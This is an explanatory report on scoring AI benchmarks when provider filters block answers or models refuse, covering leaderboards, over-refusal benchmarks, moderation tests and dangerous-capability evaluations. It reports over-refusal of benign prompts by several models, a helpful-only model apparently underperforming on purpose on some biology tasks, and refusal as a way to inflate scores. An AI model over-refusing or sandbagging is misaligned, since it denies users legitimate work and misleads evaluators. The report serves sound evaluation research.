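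- A law firm will see few blocks. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's legal research test by only about one point.
- A company that runs large computer systems would get about 11% of the tasks in SRE Bench done without a fallback and 23% with one, so it needs to know which setting produced the score.
- A vetted security company may be able to use Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, so a strict score for Fable 5.1 could be far too low for its purposes.
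- A hospital that fears wrong answers more than missing ones would want to see the two counted separately, as in the comparison of Birch and Alder.

The strict score suits only the computer company, and only if the company doesn't use a fallback. The other three need the block rate, which only researchers would get under the compromise.

Researchers also want different things from a score. Those tracking AI progress want to know what the model can do without the filter, while those studying how companies treat their users want the blocks left in. Published scores also reach people they weren't meant for. A journalist may well report a strict score from a buyers' leaderboard as a measure of how clever the model is.

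The scoring rule should depend on the claim. A blocked question should count as a failure in a claim about what a particular service delivered on a stated date with stated settings, but not in a claim about what the model can do.

If a leaderboard has room for only one accuracy figure, strict accuracy is the safer choice, as long as the block rate appears beside it. Strict accuracy requires no assumption about answers nobody saw, and readers can calculate the answered-only score from the two numbers. Kassianik and colleagues do roughly this for their hacking challenges, and they also convert refusals into an equivalent number of challenges. At three runs per challenge, seven refused runs equal about 2.3 challenges out of 39.

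### When the model itself declines

The case for scoring a refusal as zero is stronger when the model writes it than when an external filter blocks the answer. The model received the question, so it faced the same test as the others, and the refusal comes largely from its training, which is part of the model. If refusals were left out of the score, a model could also score higher by refusing questions it would probably get wrong, which models can partly predict.

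A refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't have answered. In Kashif and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 refused far more prompts about North Koreans than about Americans, and the difference is unlikely to reflect what the model knew. A score that counts refusals as wrong is therefore a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

A score for a service should treat model refusals and provider blocks alike. Suppose an evaluator counts refusals as wrong but leaves out blocks, and two services decline the same 20 harmless questions and each get 60 of the other 80 right. One declines because of its model's training and scores 60%, while the other uses a filter and scores 75%, even though their customers got the same answers. The first provider could gain 15 points by moving its refusals from the model into a filter. The distinction is still useful for studying the model, since removing the filter would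 recover answers that the filter blocked but not ones the model declined to give.

When a question is faulty, it matters whether a refusal was justified. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes some questions with no well-defined answer, taken from submissions that were rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions. The right response, which the paper calls a "diagnostic refusal", is to say that the question has no definite answer as written, ideally with a short explanation. Confident solutions and refusals that don't address the mathematics both count as wrong.

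By that standard, a model deserves credit for finding the flaw, and a provider block could never earn any. Xun and colleagues counted GPT-5's replies about missing figures in the Japanese medical questions as wrong, but those replies would probably earn credit too. Their rule makes sense for a licensing exam with sound questions, but less so for questions the researchers had deliberately made incomplete.

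Declining to answer a valid question earns no point, even with a good reason. If Anthropic blocks a toxicology exam question, a zero means only that the service didn't answer, not that it was wrong to block the question. Evaluators would also find it hard to give credit for justified blocks, because they rarely know what caused a block.

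## What changes when the test concerns harmful content or dangerous knowledge?

When a benchmark tests whether a model declines harmful requests, a block by the provider's filter can count as a correct response, though it would count as a wrong answer on a chemistry exam. If the filter stops a request for help making a nerve agent, the user gets nothing, which is what the test's designers want.

### When refusing is the right answer

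A test containing only harmful requests is flawed because a model that refuses everything gets full marks. So does a hosted model whose badly tuned filter blocks every request.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models through five existing tests. Three of the tests contain only unsafe prompts or attacks, and an AI judge rates how harmful each reply is. An empty reply can't do much harm, so a block should score well on all three. BBQ consists of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias with right answers, so a block there is a missed question. XSTest has 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and the judge considers helpfulness as well as harm.

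Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. For instance, a user might ask how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, or how to kill a neighbour. A filter that reacts to the word "kill" correctly blocks the second question but also wrongly blocks the first. The lab now has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best ones well.

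Harmless prompts still separate models clearly in biology. Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* lists nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, so a test with only those prompts would rate all nine as about equally safe. On benign research prompts, Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. RefusalBench combines the two rates in a measure called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

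A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J score of zero. Grok's J is at least 0.92, and Kimi's is at most 0.09.

The rate of refusals and blocks on harmless prompts depends on which prompts the evaluator picks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low refusal rates on benign prompts in tests about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But when seconds0 sent Fable 5 harmless academic questions, the classifier blocked 36% of them. Both results can be right, because a test's harmless prompts only reveal an oversensitive biology filter if some of them are about biology.

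Detection errors also distort scores more here than in a test of ability, where a missed refusal counts as wrong anyway. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* covers 26 models and two sets of 150 prompts, one sensitive but harmless and the other toxic. A program searches each reply for refusal phrases. An empty reply from a provider's filter contains no such phrase, so the program will treat the block as an answer unless it handles empty replies separately. The model then wrongly gains a point when the filter blocks a harmless prompt and wrongly loses one when it blocks a toxic prompt.

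### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, weighted toward refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones.

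The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids much of the dispute over dual-use questions, but a good score is therefore weak evidence of how a service handles legitimate questions from, for example, a toxicologist.

Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. It wanted to simulate how a motivated person could use each model, and such a person could download an open-weight model and run it without a filter. This approach tests a model like Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter.

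A hosted model's refusal rate therefore includes requests that its provider's filters block. Suppose that Birch and Alder, the two invented models from earlier sections, each receive 100 harmful requests. Birch's filter blocks 50 and the model refuses 40 of the other 50, so the service declines 90. Alder has no filter and refuses 85. Birch's service declines more of the harmful requests, but Alder may well have better safety training.

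Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. The filter blocked 50 of Birch's 100 requests, and the model refused 40 of the rest. The count of 40 makes the model look less cautious than it is, since it refused 80% of the requests that reached it. It might also have refused many of the blocked requests, especially if the filter caught the most blatant ones. Without the filter, Birch would have refused between 40 and 90 requests. Alder's 85 falls inside that range, so separating blocks from refusals doesn't show which model is more cautious.

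### When the model has to label harmful material

Some companies use AI models as content moderators, which sort posts into harmful and acceptable ones. A refusal is no use to them, because they asked for a label. But a block still hints at one, since filters are supposed to stop harmful material, and Sharshar and colleagues counted every blocked joke as a "harmful" label. This table compares their rule with the two more common ones:

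| Correct label | Block counts as "harmful" | Block counts as an error | Block left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Right | Wrong | No score |
| Safe | Wrong | Wrong | No score |

Suppose Birch is asked to label 100 jokes. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 are blocked, 18 of which are harmful. Birch scores 78% under the first rule, 60% under the second and 75% under the third. The first rule credits Birch with 18 correct answers it never produced. This rule gives a higher score than leaving the blocks out whenever the share of blocked jokes that are harmful is higher than the model's accuracy on the jokes it answered.

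Sharshar and colleagues chose the rule because leaving out blocked jokes could remove difficult ones and inflate a model's score, and because they wanted to test every model on the same set. The rule also makes practical sense if it matches how a website would use the model, hiding any post that triggers a block. But the score then reflects the model and filter together.

On the video test, the rule would have ranked a model that was blocked on every video above all the real models. Because 1,037 of the 1,202 videos are harmful, the blocked model would have scored 86% accuracy, while the best real model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 69.4%. On the text and image tests, which have nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a model blocked on every item would have scored only about 50%.

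In practice, blocks were too rare to matter. Sharshar and colleagues suggest in their main text that stricter safeguards contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's low scores, but their appendix says that blocks didn't materially affect the results. The numbers support the appendix. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.4% on Arabic memes, 13.8 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70.2%. It had 18 blocked or empty responses across all 6,005 memes, and even if all 18 were Arabic and counted as wrong, they would explain only 0.8 points of the gap. Blocks also can't explain why it found fewer of the harmful memes, because under this rule a blocked harmful meme counts as found.

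Counting blocks as errors, as CRADLE Bench did in its appendix, gives no credit when a filter correctly blocks a harmful post. It is also the easier rule to apply when there are more than two labels, because a block might suggest that a post is harmful but doesn't show whether it contains racism, a threat or a description of drug use.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on labels of this more detailed kind. In one task, models had to find every violation in each of 1,400 texts, choosing from 12 types. In the other, they judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for an esports chat, for example, allow most insults but forbid insults about gender. A provider's filter doesn't apply those rules, so counting its blocks as "violation" labels would often be wrong for rude posts that the chat allows.

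Dong and colleagues removed models with "excessive refusal rates" from the main results, including two open-weight models from OpenAI. In the first task, GPT-oss 120B refused 58.3% of the texts and GPT-oss 20B refused 91.9%. Most of the refusals were empty or null responses, but the researchers attribute them to the models' own safety training, not to a provider's filter, so an empty response doesn't prove that a provider blocked the request.

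GPT-oss 20B answered only 114 of the 1,400 texts in the first task, so removing it from the accuracy ranking seems reasonable. But the task includes 420 safe texts, and even if all 114 answers were on safe texts, the model must have refused at least 306 of them, or 73%. A company looking for a moderator would want to know that, and a ranking that leaves the model out doesn't show it. Dong and colleagues publish the refusal counts in an appendix.

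The second task suggests they removed more than necessary. GPT-oss 20B refused about 94% of the texts under three of the rule sets, but only 33% under the fourth, which was for a coding forum. The texts were the same each time, so the rules or their wording made a large difference. GPT-oss 120B refused 12.7% under the coding rules, which left 87% coverage, enough for a useful score with a range around it.

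### When a low score is reassuring

AI developers also test whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. A high score on such a test is a warning, and people take a low score as a sign that the model is fairly safe to release. If the evaluator counts blocked responses as wrong answers, a filter makes the model look less knowledgeable, and therefore safer, than it is.

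Inspect typically scores a block as zero by default, so someone who tested a hosted model's knowledge of virology and didn't look at the logs could mistake an effective filter for a lack of knowledge. Technical failures also lower the score. Anthropic found that a few tool-calling errors had affected its earlier biology results for Claude Opus 4.8 and published revised scores, though the differences were very small.

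To avoid this problem, developers test versions without the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers for these subjects but is still trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, made earlier in development, which has neither the classifiers nor the training to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic's system card reports the biology results under the name Mythos 5, but several of them come from the helpful-only version:

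| Test | Version tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT, virology questions with images | Earlier helpful-only | 0.56 (human experts averaged 0.221) |
| Two long virology tasks | Earlier helpful-only | 0.77 and 0.91 (Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable) |
| Evading the checks of DNA suppliers | Earlier helpful-only | Viable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method |
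| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Final Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both |
| Exercise on protecting a crop from disease | Final Mythos 5 | Two of three teams of general biologists beat all three specialist teams |

Anthropic used the final model for the last two tests because they tended not to trigger refusals. It didn't directly compare the final model with the helpful-only version, but expects the two to have broadly similar abilities in this area. The VCT score of 0.56 was therefore measured on only one version and is an estimate of how the other would score.

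A filter could easily have reversed the comparison with human experts. If it had blocked more than about 61% of the VCT questions at random, and Anthropic had counted the blocks as wrong, the score would have fallen below the experts' 0.221. Fable 5 went on sale with nearly all biology queries blocked, so its VCT score would probably have been close to zero if blocks counted as wrong. If Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked questions instead, the test would mostly have measured Opus 4.8, which scored 0.47.

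The cybersecurity results were similar. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers routed the work to Opus 4.8. Only the Mythos 5 results therefore show what the underlying model can do.

The public can use only Fable 5, so its results matter for judging the public service. Results without the filters matter too, because Anthropic also worries about people who might get the model without them. It thinks a determined attempt by a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A stolen copy wouldn't come with Anthropic's classifiers. Someone might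 also break through the safeguards on the public version, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible in cybersecurity.

Even testing the helpful-only version may not show a model's full ability. Anthropic saw signs that it considered refusing, or doing worse than it could, on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this changed its conclusions. The 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks was also lower than the 0.81 of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks, and doesn't believe the newer model is less capable.

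### What can outside evaluators conclude?

Outside evaluators can remove only the safeguards that the developer lets them remove. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, asks companies what access they give. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's outside evaluators had three kinds of access before a release, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The kinds of access differ in what can lower a score besides ignorance:

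| Access | What else can lower the score |
| --- | --- |
| The normal service with its usual filters | Provider blocks and the model's own refusals |
| The service with filters switched off | The model's own refusals |
| A helpful-only or base model | Any remaining reluctance, and poor prompting |

A base model hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without refusal training.

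A high score is informative with any of these kinds of access. If a model beats human experts on virology questions despite its filters, it has the knowledge, and removing the filters could only reveal more. A low score is harder to interpret, so the evaluator can use the score range, counting the model's own refusals as well as the blocks. The model has reached a danger threshold if the whole range is above that threshold, and has stayed below it only if the whole range is below.

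Suppose an outside evaluator sends 100 virology questions to a public service and uses the experts' average of 22.1% as the threshold. If the filter blocks 60 questions and the model gets 15 right, the possible scores range from 15% to 75%, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model knows more than the experts. If the filter blocks only 5 and the model gets 10 right, the range is 10% to 15%, which is evidence of limited knowledge, at least on questions like these.

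An evaluator with only public access can still test the service, for example by measuring how often it gives harmful help under stated conditions. This measurement could help a regulator decide whether the filters work, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could do without them.

Harmless tasks that need similar skills can provide a little evidence about dangerous abilities. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to predict which modified versions of a non-pathogenic virus, used to carry gene therapies, will assemble correctly. Anthropic treats the result as an early indicator, and calls this ability "necessary but insufficient" evidence of more worrying abilities. But outsiders may not be able to run even this kind of test on a service like Fable 5, which kept its blocks on virology and molecular design.

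## How can results be reported with and without blocked answers?

An evaluator who can't remove a filter can still publish enough counts for readers to apply whichever scoring rule suits their question, which they couldn't do with a single percentage.

### A table that readers can recompute

Suppose Birch and Alder, the two invented models, take a longer test of 500 science questions. Each question goes into exactly one of the rows from "correct" to "cut off or unreadable", so those rows add up to 500.

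| | Birch | Alder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions sent | 500 | 500 |
| Correct | 300 | 320 |
| Wrong | 100 | 170 |
| Blocked, biology | 66 | 0 |
| Blocked, cybersecurity | 10 | 0 |
| Blocked, no category given | 4 | 0 |
| Refused by the model | 12 | 4 |
| Technical failure after retries | 3 | 5 |
| Cut off or unreadable | 5 | 1 |
| **Coverage** | 80% | 98% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 60% | 64% |
| **Answered-only accuracy** | 75% | 65.3% |
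| **Score range** | 60–76% | 64% |

Readers who prefer a different scoring rule can apply it to the counts. Leaving out the blocks but counting model refusals as wrong gives Birch 300/420, or 71.4%, and Alder 64%. Leaving out only the technical failures gives Birch 60.4% and Alder 64.6%. If each wrong answer loses a point, as on AA-Omniscience, and every non-answer scores zero, Birch gets 40 and Alder 30. The last calculation requires the number of wrong answers, which many results tables omit.

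Readers can reweight scores by subject, or compare two models on the questions both answered, only if the evaluator publishes the outcome of each question and not just totals. Saban and colleagues released every response and judge record from GlobeBench, so anyone can rescore the test without paying to run it again. If the test is private, the evaluator could publish each question's number, subject and outcome while keeping its text secret.

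*EnigmaForge* has a published table close to this one, with columns for filtered, transport (connection failures), invalid and answered, but the columns overlap. Claude Opus 5 has 176 filtered attempts and 424 answered ones, which account for all 600, so its 35 invalid replies must be among the 424. If those replies were unusable, its coverage was about 65%, not 71%. MiniMax M3 has 597 answers and no blocks or connection failures, which leaves three attempts unexplained. These were probably cut off, because the model finished within its thinking budget 99.5% of the time on the main leaderboard.

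A run with fallback needs two more rows, one for the number of questions the second model answered and one for the number it got right. The category rows may then be hard to fill in. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of a block when a fallback answers the request, although Anthropic describes a category label on the hand-over marker. It would be sensible to check a few logged responses before relying on either description.

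If a judge model grades the answers, its own refusals need a row too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which covers a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports that Claude, used as the judge, refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the candidate model had written. The same happened in all eight of the project's earlier sets of results. The averages were already correct, but readers couldn't see that they left out those two questions. The project now reports the number of scored questions in each cell and counts the judge's refusals separately.

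Judges can also decline the same material at very different rates. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, one judge declined a quarter of the questions about relevance and another declined none. The benchmark therefore reports the worst-case range next to the answered-only estimate.

### Which conditions should the evaluator record?

The same model can produce different counts under different conditions, so the table needs a list of them.

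| Record | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Dates of the first and last requests | A provider can retune a filter without renaming the model |
| Provider, access route and region | Services that sell the same model may filter it differently, and a provider may apply different rules in different countries |
| Filter settings and any special access | A vetted account may have fewer blocks than an ordinary one |
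| Agent software and version | Fable 5.1 refused three times as often in one agent program as in another |
| Retry rule for blocks, and for technical failures | Extra attempts can turn blocks into answers |
| Fallback models, in order, or "none" | The second model's correct answers raise the score |
| Treatment of partial outputs | One evaluator may grade a half-finished answer that another discards |
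| Method of detecting refusals | A missed refusal counts as a wrong answer and lowers answered-only accuracy |

Inspect can request a fallback only on Anthropic's own API. If the evaluator reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or sends the requests in batches, Inspect prints a warning and ignores the fallback setting. The result is then strict accuracy instead of a fallback-assisted score, and the evaluator may not notice the change.

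Saban and colleagues report most of these conditions for GlobeBench. They say that no fallback model answered any blocked request, and that they counted a block as a refusal even when it came with partial text, which happened in 24 of the 3,696 cases (21 of them with Claude Opus 5.5). They also say that 628 of their retries ran at a lower reasoning setting than the original requests, and that none of those retries produced a correct answer.

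Their retry rule shows how hard it is to be exact, though. They retried a request only if it failed at the provider, returned no visible answer, or reached the token limit before answering. Most blocked requests also return no visible answer, so it is unclear whether they retried those. A separate line for blocks would make this clear.

The evaluator should describe any check for refusals that the detection method missed. Kashif and colleagues searched all their unflagged replies for other refusal wordings and found no more refusals. They also say that they didn't estimate the miss rate from a random sample, which helps readers judge how far to trust the count.

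### Does a ranking survive the blocks?

With these counts, a reader can test whether blocks might have decided a ranking. A reader can be sure that one model would lead without the filters only if the bottom of its score range is above the top of the other model's. On a shared test, this means it has more correct answers than the other model has correct and blocked answers combined.

On GlobeBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 809 tasks and had none blocked, so its range is a single figure, 49.57%. Opus 5.5 solved 430 and had 675 blocked, so its range is 26.3% to 67.7%. Astra's 809 lies between Opus 5.5's minimum of 430 and its maximum of 1,105 (430 + 675), so neither model passes the test, and the data don't show which would score higher without blocks.

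The same test shows how much of the leaderboard is settled. Sixteen of the 20 models had no blocks. The table gives the number of those that each of the other four would surely beat, and the ranks it could have had without its filter:

| Model | Score range | Surely ahead of | Possible rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.3–67.7% | 14 of 16 | 1st to 6th |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.6–62.6% | 8 of 16 | 1st to 12th |
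| Claude Opus 5 | 15.9–79.9% | 6 of 16 | 1st to 14th |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.3–87.5% | 2 of 16 | 1st to 18th |

Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the test settles the order of 150 of them. All 40 unsettled pairs include at least one of these four Claude models. The blocks don't affect the order of Grok and Qwen, but the ranges alone can't show which of any two of the four Claude models ranks higher.

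This test is demanding because it allows that a model might have solved every blocked task. An evaluator could add a milder test and state its assumption. If none of the four models would have done better on its blocked tasks than on the ones it answered, Astra would rank first. That assumption is fairly plausible here because the classifiers blocked code much more often than games, which were among the easier tasks.

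The test also applies only to claims about what the models could do without filters, not to claims about what customers received.

### Blocks and sampling error

Even a model with no blocks has some uncertainty in its score, because a different set of tasks would have given a slightly different result. Saban and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by drawing 1,632 tasks at random from their test, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of Astra's scores ran from 47.06% to 52.02%.

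Opus 5.5's score range expresses uncertainty from limited data, while a confidence interval expresses uncertainty from sampling. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a study of how to estimate local public opinion without detailed census data, makes this distinction and notes that such a range "has no natural centre". The middle of Opus 5.5's range is 47%, but nothing in the data makes 47% a better guess than 35% or 60%.

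The simplest way to show both kinds of uncertainty is to calculate the sampling error at each end of the range. For Opus 5.5, the usual formula for a proportion gives about 2.1 points at the bottom and 2.3 at the top:

- Score range: 26.3% to 67.7%
- Score range with 95% sampling error: 24.2% to 70.0%

On a chart, a thick bar could show the score range and thin lines at its ends the sampling error.

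Because of sampling error, a model that "surely" beats another in the ranking test might also fail to do so on a different set of tasks. Opus 5.5 would surely beat Qwen 3.8 Max on these 1,632 tasks, but its lead could be as small as 17 tasks, which could disappear by chance on another set. In practice Opus 5.5 is very likely better, since its lead would be that small only if it failed all 675 blocked tasks.

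Each model answered each GlobeBench task only once, so neither figure's interval reflects how much the model's answers might vary between runs. A filter can also block a prompt in one run and allow it in the next, so evaluators should repeat at least part of the test if their budget allows, and report the block rate for each run. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance, or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. An answered-only score reported with an ordinary confidence interval and no mention of the blocks could have all three faults.

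### Why choose the rule before seeing the results?

Birch beats Alder under some scoring rules and loses under others. An evaluator who has already seen the results can find a reasonable argument for whichever rule makes their preferred model win, perhaps without realising that the results influenced the choice. This is a particular risk when a company tests its own model.

Fixing the rule in advance removes that freedom. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice. The evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start work with the model. The draft report is useful here because it makes them choose the columns of the results table before they have any results.

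The rule should cover every outcome, including mundane ones. Xun and colleagues, for example, specify what happens to results that are missing from both the original run and its backups.

Some outcomes will still be unexpected, as when OpenAI's filter rejected harmless probability questions in the study by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali. A small trial run catches many such cases. If the evaluators have to change the rule after the main run has started, they can report the date and reason, and give the scores under both versions.

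Preregistering the scoring rule protects less against bias when evaluators already know which models get blocked. By September 2026, an evaluator could easily have guessed that strict scoring would lower the Claude models' scores on a cybersecurity test, and chosen the rule accordingly. Publishing all the counts helps because readers can then apply the other rule themselves.

### What does official guidance ask for?

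The Network that recommends preregistration has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document in July as the group's first best practice guidance. It asks evaluators to:

- record whether safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice
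- name the provider and any known details of how it runs the model
- keep full logs for both the tested model and any judge
- read transcripts, especially of failed runs, for signs of refusal

This covers most of the conditions listed above, but the guidance doesn't specify whether a refusal counts as wrong, and interpreting results is outside its scope. It defines refusals as cases where a model declines "due to safeguards", without separating the model's own refusals from provider blocks. As a result, two evaluators could both follow the guidance carefully and publish different scores for Birch, one 60% and the other 75%.

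The guidance also allows evaluators to reword prompts to reduce refusals when measuring the upper limit of a model's ability, provided they document each change. It says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. Rewording is reasonable for measuring that upper limit, but the resulting block rate no longer shows how often customers would be blocked with the original prompts.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of more detailed guidance for US evaluators. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, and a rule for reporting blocked answers would belong there. NIST also asked readers to point out important practices that were missing.

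*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a narrower standard for AI developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological dangers, has the most specific requirement. Its minimum requirements include stating which safeguards each tested version had and, where relevant, how far refusals affected the evaluation, for example by giving the number of questions on which refusals occurred.

The number of refusals is enough to calculate a score range if the report also gives the total number of questions and the number correct, and if it counts blocks as refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a disclosure standard, so a developer can meet its requirement to report refusals under any scoring rule. The requirement isn't specific to biology, and ordinary benchmarks could adopt it almost unchanged.

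### The costs of publishing two scores

Publishing two accuracy figures makes selective quotation easier. Birch's maker can advertise 75% while a competitor says Birch scored 60%, both quoting the same table. Publishing only one figure wouldn't prevent this for long, since Birch's maker could run the test itself, but it would give journalists fewer figures to choose from.

Explanations also get lost when people copy numbers. In CRADLE Bench, Byun and colleagues print Gemini's scores on 586 posts in the same columns as other models' scores on 600. They explain this in the caption and an appendix, but a copied row includes neither. Putting the count in the cell, as the Manacá team does, is safer because a figure such as "75% of 400 answered" is harder to misquote than "75%" with a footnote.

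A leaderboard still has to rank models by some score, and readers will treat the top model as the winner. Neither *EnigmaForge*'s warning about lower bounds nor Vals AI's second set of scores changed the order of their leaderboards.

Sorting by strict accuracy is reasonable if the rank column also shows the ranks each model could have had without blocks. Opus 5.5's entry on GlobeBench would then read "3rd (1st to 6th without blocks)". This takes up more space than a plain "3rd" and makes a leaderboard look less decisive, and companies will dislike seeing a rival's possible first place next to their own. On GlobeBench, 18 of the 20 models would need the extra text, because four had blocks and another 14 have scores inside Fable 5's range.
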